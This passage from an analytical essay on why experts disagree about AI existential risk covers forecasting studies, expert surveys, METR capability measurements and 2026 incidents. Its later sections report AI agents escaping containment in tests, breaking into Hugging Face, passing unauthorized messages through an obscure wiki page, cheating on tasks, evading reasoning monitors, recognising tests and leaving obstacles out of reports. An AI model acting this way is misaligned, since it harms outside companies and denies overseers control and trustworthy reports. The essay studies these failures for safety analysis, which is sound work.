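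The participants read, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarize the other's position. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, the skeptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The skeptics had little to do with that fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4.

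Yet the groups agreed almost exactly about the arrival of powerful AI, defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
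| At least one of several severe harms from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The median skeptic's lack of concern therefore can't come from doubt that machines will match people at cognitive work this century. If an existential catastrophe from AI requires powerful AI, dividing the overall risk by the chance of powerful AI gives the risk conditional on powerful AI, which is about 0.13% for the skeptics and 23% for the concerned. These figures are rough because the medians for the two questions may come from different people. By these estimates, the skeptics resemble the invented skeptic B, who expects highly capable AI and thinks people will be able to control it.

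But they may doubt AI's capabilities in a way that the question about powerful AI doesn't test. Some of them accept that AI will be intelligent but doubt that intelligence will soon make it powerful. They argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that even an AI able to do most cognitive work would leave a "long tail" of tasks that require humans.

This doubt could explain the whole gap only if the skeptics practically ruled out superintelligence this century. Suppose a skeptic thinks only AI far beyond humans could cause an existential catastrophe, and gives such AI a 5% chance by 2100. An overall risk of 0.12% then implies a 2.4% risk if such AI is built, which is much higher than 0.13% but only about a tenth of the concerned group's 23%. To match that 23%, the skeptic would have to put the chance of such AI by 2100 at about 0.5%. Skeptics who thought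 it more likely than that must also have been more optimistic than the concerned group about what would happen if it came.

### What the two groups disagreed about

Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main sources of the disagreement. Two of them belong to each doubt.

| Question that divided the groups | Doubt it belongs to |
|---|---|
| How long will it take AI to get far beyond humans in all relevant domains? | Capability skepticism |
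| Would killing every living human remain difficult for an advanced AI? | Capability skepticism |
| How often will AI systems develop goals that could lead to human extinction? | Alignment optimism |
| How well will society respond to the dangers? | Alignment optimism |

Doubting that an AI could kill everyone counts as capability skepticism because it concerns what an AI could achieve if it tried. This doubt seems to have mattered to the skeptics, who thought AI was about eight times as likely to kill most of humanity as to cause an existential catastrophe. For the concerned group, the ratio was only 1.6. But the groups' forecasts still differ 32-fold when they concern the death of most people instead of nearly everyone, so the disagreement isn't mainly about survivors in remote places.

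The 405-year gap between the displacement dates is harder to interpret. Displacement meant AI dominating humans at least as much as humans dominated other species in 2023. Someone could answer 2450 because they expect AI to improve slowly, or because they expect superintelligence in 2060 but think people will keep control of it and remain the main force shaping the future. The Forecasting Research Institute says it hasn't fully explained the long delay between powerful AI and displacement. Displacement also isn't necessarily bad, so someone who gives an early date may not expect a catastrophe.

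The groups also started from different assumptions. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. Slow change would delay superintelligence and give society time to respond, so the assumption supports both doubts, as it does for LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor. The concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. By that comparison, early superintelligence would be dangerous, because the other species had no time to adapt and no way to resist.

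Over 1,000 years, the forecasts are much closer together. This is partly because the question covers more outcomes, including a 50% fall in population and a collapse in people's well-being, and also counts harm from misuse and accidents. The skeptics' 30% therefore can't be compared directly with their 0.12%, but at 30% they are still far from confident that AI will turn out well. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." The skeptics spread the danger over the whole millennium, while the concerned group expects most of it before 2100.

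These results don't show how common such views are. The researchers chose participants for their opposing views, and the skeptics were mostly professional generalists, not the computer scientists and writers who argue against AI risk in public. The project's funder, Open Philanthropy, also recommended some of the concerned participants. Superforecasters' good records come mostly from questions that resolve within two years, and nobody knows how well the same skills work over 77 years. The journal *Risk Analysis* later published a version of the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

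### What would change the forecasters' minds

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their estimates of the risk by 2100. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. For the most promising ones, each forecaster estimated how likely the event was and how high the risk would be if it happened. A good crux involves an event that has a reasonable chance of happening and would change the risk estimates a lot.

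Both the skeptics and the concerned group cared whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organization would find AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics had found theoretical arguments for such behavior unconvincing, but a real demonstration would worry them. If testers found no such AI by 2030, the concerned group would be somewhat less worried, because AI would have improved for years without showing these abilities.

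Otherwise the groups wanted different evidence. The skeptics' best questions were about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways, while the concerned group's were about alignment and research on it. Progress in many other AI capabilities and the near-term economic effects of AI made little difference to either group. We should expect this if the skeptics already thought powerful AI was coming. News that AI had passed another test would mostly confirm what they believed, whereas a new lethal technology would weaken their belief that killing everyone is hard, and power-seeking would weaken their belief that dangerous goals are rare.

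Even the best questions would have a limited effect on the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a question about as informative as one that at least half of each group could find. A skeptic puts the overall risk at 1% and the chance of the event at 20%. The skeptic's estimate rises to 3.4% if the event happens and falls to 0.4% if it doesn't. A concerned person who starts at 25% might drop to 6.2% after good news that had a 20% chance, or rise to 29.7% without it. So a skeptic who gets bad news may still be far below a concerned person who gets good news. The researchers calculated that the answer to the METR question would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average.

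Another question that scored well for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The researchers think the most likely reason is that when people you trust change their minds, it suggests they have learned something new. Social pressure might also explain it. Either way, someone whose community holds both doubts may keep or drop them together, even if the arguments for them are separate.

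Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the disagreement, because both groups could summarize the opposing arguments well. But the concerned group took arguments with many steps more seriously than the skeptics did. A commenter on the institute's account of the project thought this might simply follow from their positions, since skeptics can point out that nothing like an AI catastrophe has ever happened, while worried people have to explain why the future will be different. Another commenter said that the concerned group began its summary of its own case with the claim that many things have to go right for humanity to survive, and that the skeptics left this claim out when they summarized the case. If that is accurate, the skeptics were still listing what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen while the concerned group listed what must go right to prevent one, the same difference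 as between Bentham's Bulldog and Harms.

### "Controllable tools" and "uncontrollable agents"

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who research AI or work with it. ("P(doom)" is an informal term for someone's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. People with strong opinions about AI safety may have been more likely to reply, though it isn't clear which opinions this would overrepresent.

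Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. That is a demanding standard, so someone could say AGI is far away while expecting AI to do most office work within a few years. The table shows five of the statements, with the share of all respondents who agreed and the average rating in each profession.

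| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
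| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The two doubts seem to go together when we compare professions. Academics and people in industry are less confident than safety researchers that existing methods will lead to powerful AI, and more confident that AI could be switched off. But the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship program in Cambridge. Differences between professions also don't show that the same individuals hold both doubts.

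Field found that answers tended to fall into two clusters. People with the "AI as a controllable tool" view think that AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can turn them off, and that the risks are overstated. People with the "AI as an uncontrollable agent" view expect advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

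The tool cluster contains only one of the two doubts, the doubt that AI will be hard to control. The absence of goals and the off switch are reasons for alignment optimism, and the remaining belief is about the overall size of the risk. Neither cluster includes the statement about existing methods or the statement that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Field writes that agreement with the statement about AGI is "highly correlated with other beliefs" and plots it against the other answers in an appendix, but doesn't say in the text which beliefs or how strong the correlations are. Field built the network of beliefs that defines the clusters from the statements with the strongest correlations, and this one wasn't among them.

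That statement is a poor measure of capability skepticism because it combines a forecast with a priority. Someone who expects AGI in 2080 might disagree with it because preparation will take decades. Someone who expects AGI in five years but thinks it will be harmless could not reject the forecast without also seeming worried.

The "timelines" in the clusters can also mislead, because they describe when people want AGI, not when they expect it. People with the tool view prefer shorter timelines in this sense. Field asked when we *should* build AGI, with answers from "never" to "as fast as possible". Those who wanted it soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who wanted it never to be built. That makes sense, since anyone who thinks people can turn AGI off has less reason to delay it.

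Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Among people who knew "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. People who knew more about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with almost any goal would seek things like resources and self-preservation, were less likely to call the risks overstated. But that correlation was only −0.23, and while reading about safety may make people worry, worry may also lead them to read about it. Field also gave respondents a short passage to read and found no clear effect on their beliefs. The forecasting project is stronger evidence against Field's explanation, because its skeptics studied the arguments for weeks and their median forecast barely moved.

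Some written answers show how individuals combine the views. When Field asked about the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent wrote that neural networks, including LLMs, could never produce AGI, but that people could certainly use AI tools where they don't belong, such as to control a vehicle directly. That is close to Marcus's position. Another respondent expressed both doubts, though only about current systems, writing that current LLMs lack the reasoning abilities needed to create new knowledge and have "no intrinsic motivations or objectives".

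### Optimistic arguments on the Lex Fridman podcast

Surveys can cover only the reasons that researchers have thought of. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong instead collected what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said between April 2018 and March 2026 about AI's effects. Language models from DeepSeek and Anthropic separately broke each guest's argument into conclusions and supporting premises, and an OpenAI model combined the results. Two doctoral students checked 200 of these chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation.

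The guests drew 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The models then grouped the chains by causal mechanism and found 38 optimistic mechanisms. In the largest group, ten speakers argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, because progress is narrow and gradual and may need major breakthroughs. In another, five speakers argued in six chains that AI is designed rather than evolved and so lacks the drives that would make it a threat.

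Koçak and colleagues arranged the mechanisms under five questions that divide optimists from pessimists, not under the two doubts. Sorted by doubt, they look like this:

| What the mechanism expresses | Mechanisms | Chains | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability skepticism | 8 | 21 | No near-term path to superintelligence; bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion |
| Alignment optimism | 13 | 38 | No evolved drives; people can oversee AI and shut it down; rival AIs keep each other in check |
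| Priority objection | 3 | 13 | Nuclear weapons and climate change matter more |
| None of these | 14 | 29 | Superintelligence will solve other threats; films taught people to fear robots |

Some of these classifications are debatable. In eight of the chains under alignment optimism, the speakers argue that the risk comes from human misuse, because AI is a tool with no will of its own. They deny that AI will act against us, but not that it could help cause a disaster. In six chains in the last row, the speakers argue that superintelligence would save humanity from other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. They must be assuming that it would be on our side, so they could count as alignment optimists too. However we sort these cases, more chains fall under alignment optimism than under capability skepticism, although the most common single mechanism is a doubt about capability.

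The table doesn't show whether the same guests used both kinds of argument, because the published catalog gives the number of speakers for each mechanism but not their names. The ten speakers who saw no near-term path to superintelligence and the five who relied on the absence of evolved drives could be fifteen different people, or all five could be among the ten. The researchers have made their data public, so someone could check for overlap.

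Two of the mechanisms combine a claim about speed with a claim about control. In one, people build advanced AI gradually and add safeguards at each stage. In the other, AI needs huge computing facilities that take years to build, so society has time to respond to early signs. Two speakers made each argument. LeCun, whose case Koçak and colleagues set out in full, also links speed to control, and he adds that AI will have no desire to dominate. But he doesn't deny that superintelligence will arrive, so even he doesn't combine the two largest arguments in the catalog.

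Most of his dispute with Yampolskiy about control may depend on whether AI capability will grow gradually. The models identified seven points on which the two conflict and attributed four of them to that disagreement, including whether anyone can guarantee that AI will obey its guardrails. But agreeing on the pace of progress seems unlikely to settle the question of guardrails. Yampolskiy's objection is that no test can ever prove a self-modifying system safe, and slower progress would give people more time for tests without making them conclusive.

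Across all pairs of opposing arguments about existential risk, 40% of the basic disagreements were about causes, 26% were about forecasts, and only 11% were about values. The first two shares were larger than expected from the number of such claims in the arguments. This fits the forecasting project, where the groups differed over what AI would do and how soon, not over whether extinction would be bad. But causes and forecasts don't correspond neatly to the two doubts. For example, "scaling up LLMs won't produce AGI" is a causal claim about capability, and "governments will ban dangerous AI in time" is a forecast about control.

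The corpus also covers eight years of fast progress. A guest who saw no near-term path to superintelligence in 2018 may have thought differently by 2026, but the catalog treats conclusions from both years the same way. Koçak and colleagues also had to exclude 40 pairs of opposing conclusions because the same person had drawn both, sometimes in different episodes.

### Arrival dates and bad outcomes in a larger survey

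AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* collected responses from 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. It is much larger than Field's survey and comes closer to measuring the two parts of the overall risk separately, because it covers both when researchers expect AI milestones and what effects they expect from very capable AI.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that its respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047. A year earlier, the equivalent date had been 2060. But the forecast didn't give a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation until 2116, 69 years later. That gap is strange, because machines that are better than people at every task should be able to do every job. It suggests that whether a researcher looks like a capability skeptic can depend on whether the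 question is about tasks or jobs. The skeptics in the forecasting project predicted an even longer delay between AI that could do nearly all cognitive work and AI that had displaced humans.

Most of these researchers (68%) thought very capable AI was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. But 48% of those optimists put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more. The 48% are alignment optimists only in a weak sense, since a 5% chance of disaster is higher than most of the public skeptics would accept. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of all respondents put the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction at 10% or more.

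These totals don't show whether the researchers who gave the latest dates were also the least worried about the consequences. The survey is also three years old, and its respondents had brought their forecast for human-level AI forward by 13 years in the year before it.

### Why the overlap is hard to measure

In Field's survey, 42% of experts thought AGI was too far away to worry about, and 35% thought we can always turn AIs off. These two figures alone are consistent with anything from zero to 35% of experts believing both. If the beliefs were unrelated, the share would be about 15%.

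A correlation narrows the range of possible overlap, but the two beliefs may still be more independent than the word "cluster" suggests. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25. If the answers to these two statements were simply yes or no and had a correlation of exactly 0.25, then out of 100 experts, 35 would trust the off switch. About 21 of those 35 would also think AGI is too far away to worry about, and 14 would not. Those 14 would be alignment optimists without this form of capability skepticism, and there would be enough of them that one belief would not reliably predict the other.

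The way researchers choose their participants can also create a pattern that isn't there in the wider population, or hide one that is. Imagine 100 experts whose views on capability and control are unrelated, with 25 in each of the four combinations. If a study includes only those who think the overall risk is low, it leaves out the 25 who expect highly capable AI and think it would be hard to control. The 25 remaining people who expect highly capable AI are all alignment optimists, compared with half of the 50 capability skeptics. In this sample, one doubt seems to make the other less likely, but only because of how the researchers chose the participants.

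The opposite happens if we compare this group of skeptics with the 25 worried people we removed. Two thirds of the skeptics doubt that AI will be powerful and two thirds think control is manageable, while none of the worried people hold either doubt. The two doubts therefore seem to go together, even though they were unrelated among the experts we began with.

The forecasting project selected people by their estimates of the risk, so we should expect the skeptics to have more doubts about capability than the concerned group. Yet the groups' median estimates for powerful AI were 90% and 88%. At that threshold, doubts about capability did not distinguish the typical skeptic from the typical worried person. They may distinguish the two much more at a higher threshold, such as AI far beyond humans in all relevant domains, where the groups did expect different dates.

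A survey could measure the overlap by asking each expert how likely highly capable AI is by a certain date and how likely a catastrophe would be if it arrived, then publishing each expert's two answers together. Asking the second question twice would help, once for AI that arrives by 2030 and once for AI that arrives after 2060. An expert who answers 20% for the early date and 2% for the late one is relying on slow progress for both doubts, while one who answers 2% for both has reasons for optimism that would still apply if AI arrived sooner than expected.

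## Which evidence counts against which doubt?

Evidence about AI's power comes mostly from what systems accomplish on the tasks people give them, while evidence about control comes from what they do beyond those tasks and whether anyone can stop them. Both kinds of evidence grew quickly in 2025 and 2026, and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face bears on both doubts.

### Results against capability skepticism

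METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that an AI completes at a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Ramez Naam doubts that METR's chart of these horizons means much, but he reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours in early 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon on METR's original chart doubled every four months.

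A tenfold increase in time horizon is harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time the human time doubles. He found that difficulty for AI barely rises with task length between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the earlier progress look less impressive and the recent progress more impressive.

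On November 20, 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Some of these abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

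On November 5, METR published another study, this one on AI progress inside Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that by October the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, again with much uncertainty. It warned that the underlying index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so the public can't check much of this.

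A fourth result comes from OpenAI, though it is the company's own rating of its product. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that it rates "High" for AI self-improvement, according to the safety report Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### Which capability doubts the results test

These results count most against "not soon". Someone who thought highly capable AI would take many decades because they expected progress to slow down must now explain why it sped up. Skeptic A from the earlier example, who gave highly capable AI a 2% chance, should probably raise that number, and A's estimate of the overall risk would rise in proportion.

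They also test "not with LLMs", but less conclusively. Mathematics was once a standard example of what LLMs couldn't do. LeCun told an audience in Seoul on October 12, 2026, that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already built up, except in mathematics and software development, as the Korean reporter 박 (Park) (2026) wrote in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. In both fields, a computer can often check an answer automatically, so developers can use reinforcement learning to reward right answers millions of times. This is much harder when success is vague or takes years to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research. A skeptic can still say that LLMs will stall there, but that is a narrower claim than skeptics made in 2024, and METR's open-ended tasks are a way to test it.

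Even many partial successes barely count against the view that no machine will ever match people at most cognitive work, although each one removes an example of what machines supposedly can't do.

The results are equally weak evidence for or against the doubt that intelligence will bring power. Finishing a four-hour programming task does not show that a model could run a factory, win a war or keep control of a government. The break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence, because the agents gained access to another company's systems. But skeptics of this kind doubt that hacking can secure lasting power, and nothing that happened in 2026 tested that.

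### What capability skeptics can still point to

The best new evidence for the skeptics comes from AI companies. In 2026 OpenAI and Google began to publish how often AI succeeds at real tasks inside the company. From their figures, Naam puts the 80% time horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upward because researchers sometimes give AI ambiguous or impossible tasks. Extrapolations from benchmark scores give horizons of roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

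Definitions explain part of this gap. METR counts the time a generally skilled programmer would need, while an expert in the field might need as little as a tenth of that. Accounting for that difference still leaves a threefold or fourfold gap.

A constant gap would support skeptics only briefly, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-work horizon rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. The data cover only those few months at one company, and researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold the figure down. But this is the right kind of evidence, since the dispute is about work that matters rather than test scores.

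METR's own update also includes evidence that supports skeptics. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that this didn't surprise him, Newsroom America reports. He and Narayanan had already argued in August, based on two case studies, that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Their essays listed in *At a glance* also include one from June 2026 on why AI hasn't replaced software engineers and, in their view, won't. AI has advanced most in coding, so if companies still need software engineers, adoption in other occupations is likely to be even slower.

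A doubled pace is also not self-sustaining acceleration. If AI doubles the speed of research and the multiplier stays at two, ten years of progress take five. For progress to keep accelerating, each generation of AI would have to raise the multiplier by enough to make up for the remaining problems getting harder. Anthropic's staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI assisting people rather than working alone, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. METR found no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study and said it had no confidence in that conclusion.

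Outsiders disagree about how to read the study. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away. Naam replies that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. METR says it is sure that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement while the key evidence is redacted.

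### The incidents of 2026

The clearest evidence against alignment optimism is that AI agents repeatedly acted outside their authorized scope. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in July, during internal cybersecurity tests, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that outside investigators found about 1,200 agents exchanging unauthorized messages, and that 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

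OpenAI ran the models with reduced safeguards, and some tasks were impossible to complete as intended, which encouraged cheating. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, but better evidence of what happens when a developer relies on containment and it fails.

The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* also counts four cases at Anthropic and one at Meta in which agents hacked other companies. On September 16, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* added six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. California later sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general spoke of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The largest count is in a post by Marcus (2026), *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*,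 which relays an Axios report and notes that most of the incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm. These counts don't give a failure rate, which would also require knowing how many tasks agents completed without trouble.

In late September, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). This is evidence against the view that developers already know how to make their newest models obey. It also supports the view that developers will find such problems before release and hold the product back, as someone who relies on ordinary engineering would hope.

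LeCun and Marcus both say that the agents in these incidents did what people had asked or programmed them to do. The agents may have done what their training rewarded, but that doesn't make them aligned. OpenAI describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of the tasks. An agent that breaks into another company to find out how its test will be graded is not doing what its makers intended, whether the fault lies in the agent or in the instructions.

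### What optimists can cite in reply

Optimists can answer that the failures were ordinary and had known remedies. In their September essay *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that OpenAI neglected known control methods that would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. They think an extra dollar spent on control is likely to achieve more than one spent on alignment. But they don't consider control solved, and say it will keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest enough in it.

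Besides the improvements that Leike reported at Anthropic, there is some other encouraging evidence about the models' behavior. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on December 3, 2026, describes a study of models that often engage in "metagaming", which roughly means thinking about a test as a test. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect them to behave well in tests and badly in real use. The test scores were also somewhat informative, since models that scored better tended to do better in real use.

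Both sides can cite GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI found that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, even though OpenAI rated it more capable. An optimist can say that alignment kept up with capability. Mowshowitz takes the same result to mean that alignment fell behind, because he expects more capable models to be harder to align and the tests to become more misleading. OpenAI's other findings give his view some support. The newer model showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. It was also more likely to omit known obstacles when it reported on its work.

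### Caught, but not prevented

Agents escaped, people caught them, and the disclosed damage was limited. Whether this should worry an optimist depends on what that optimist expected. In the invented example below, two optimists are each 80% confident that people will be able to control highly capable AI. Both think an early incident like this was 80% likely if control is eventually going to fail, but they disagree about how likely it was if control is going to hold.

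| | Chance of such an incident if control will hold | Chance if control will fail | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks AI is safe by default | 10% | 80% | 80% | 33% |
| Expects people to recover from early failures | 60% | 80% | 80% | 75% |

The optimist who thought AI was safe by default did not expect even a small failure like this one and should change his mind. The optimist who expected small failures before large ones predicted it, but so did worried people, who call it a warning shot. Since both of these views made the failure likely, it is only weak evidence for one over the other.

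People who had studied the incident closely drew very different lessons from it. The Nation quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, as writing that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She fears that future groups of agents will hide their actions better, and that companies may hide what they find. Narayanan and Kapoor think the incident supports what they call the continuity hypothesis, because the agents' actions became widely known and provoked a fierce public reaction while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding them.

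Using the agents' clumsiness as evidence is a problem because people know only about the agents they caught, and agents that hid well would not be among them. One group of OpenAI's agents began using an obscure German wiki page in May, and outside researchers discovered this only months later. So the known cases would probably look clumsy even if some unknown ones were not.

Outside observers also disagree about which doubt the incident concerns. Scientific American quotes Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work at Meta, as saying that the test was "totally normal". In his view, the models have become powerful enough for failed tests to affect real systems. On that account, the incident is mainly news about capability. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* asks how far the incidents support the stronger claim that more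 capable systems will be difficult to control. The incidents show that one company failed to contain the agents it had, using precautions weaker than the best available. They don't show that the best available precautions would fail, or that those precautions would work on much more capable systems.

### Why control is harder to test than capability

Developers can measure most capabilities before they become dangerous. They give a model a difficult problem, and nobody gets hurt if it fails. But people can't know for certain whether they can control a system much stronger than any yet built until someone builds it, and if they can't control it, the test could cause a catastrophe.

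OpenAI concedes much of this. Nobody can test a model in every situation it might face, so the company runs fixed sets of tests for known kinds of failure, watches models during training and real work, and uses other AI agents to search for ways to make them misbehave. Each method has gaps. Fixed tests cover only failures that someone has thought of, monitors may miss misbehavior, and some failures are so rare that they may not appear for a long time.

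Tests without a failure build confidence slowly. A system that misbehaves on average three times in 10,000 tasks has about a 5% chance of passing all of 10,000 independent tests. As a rule of thumb, after n tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 3/n. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million with that confidence, a developer needs about three million tests without a failure.

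Even that calculation assumes that the tests resemble the real situation. More capable models are better at detecting artificial data and suspiciously convenient obstacles, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation may be recognizable as a test to the next. A test also can't include a real opportunity to seize power. OpenAI says that evidence that justified confidence in one generation "may no longer be sufficient for the next".

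The contrast with capability is one of degree. Capability is also getting harder to measure, as Kinniment and colleagues report, and a model that recognizes a test might deliberately do badly. Developers can test control in part. When OpenAI's auditing agents provoke a failure, the company can check whether its safeguards would have detected and contained it. A safeguard that fails against today's models will probably fail against better ones, so these tests can show that a plan is bad, though they are much less able to show that one is good enough.

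The two doubts therefore respond to evidence at different times. A capability skeptic can name a test and change his mind when a model passes it. An alignment optimist can lose confidence early, but can't have his view fully confirmed until highly capable systems have been running for a long time. Worried people who expect a dangerous system to behave well until it can win can't be refuted by any record of good behavior from weaker systems, so they should say what evidence would change their minds. The forecasters' question about AI that copies itself, acquires resources and avoids shutdown is one example.

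### How the skeptics responded

LeCun still holds both doubts. In Seoul he said that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, and that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He also said that AI improves gradually across many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear. Park reports that he said developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. In 2024, however, he claimed that LLMs are not controllable. The two statements are consistent only if fine-tuning usually works but sometimes fails, which makes the one about fine-tuning less reassuring.

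He also told Forlini that many AI companies lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. If so, people have less reason to expect these companies to control AI in practice, even if it is controllable in principle.

Marcus had always thought LLMs were both weak and uncontrollable, so the incidents confirmed what he believed. In a September 29 post, *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, he called the incidents "exactly the nightmare" he had been warning about for three years (Marcus, 2026). The post discusses a *New York Times* report that two employees had raised concerns about monitoring and executives had told them the tests must go ahead quickly. On October 10, in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, Marcus (2026) compared the agents to cars with defective brakes. A recall is a more drastic demand than the liability rules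 he had asked for before.

Marcus did not conclude that the agents were more humanlike than he had thought. In *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026), he sided with Anil Seth, who writes about AI and consciousness, against the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's popular retelling, in which secret AI "civilizations" rose and fell inside OpenAI. Seth agreed that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things". Marcus and Seth disagree with Patel about what agents are, but their view gives no reason to expect agents to be easier to contain.

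Narayanan and Kapoor changed their minds the most. They now say that their original essay concentrated on what happens once people use AI widely and paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing. They also say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Both changes make them less optimistic about how companies will behave, although they remain "cautiously optimistic" about control. They had also underestimated how uneven AI's abilities are, and so how quickly it could improve in a field such as cybersecurity. Admitting this is a step away from capability skepticism in that one field. They describe the companies' response to the incidents as a test of their framework.

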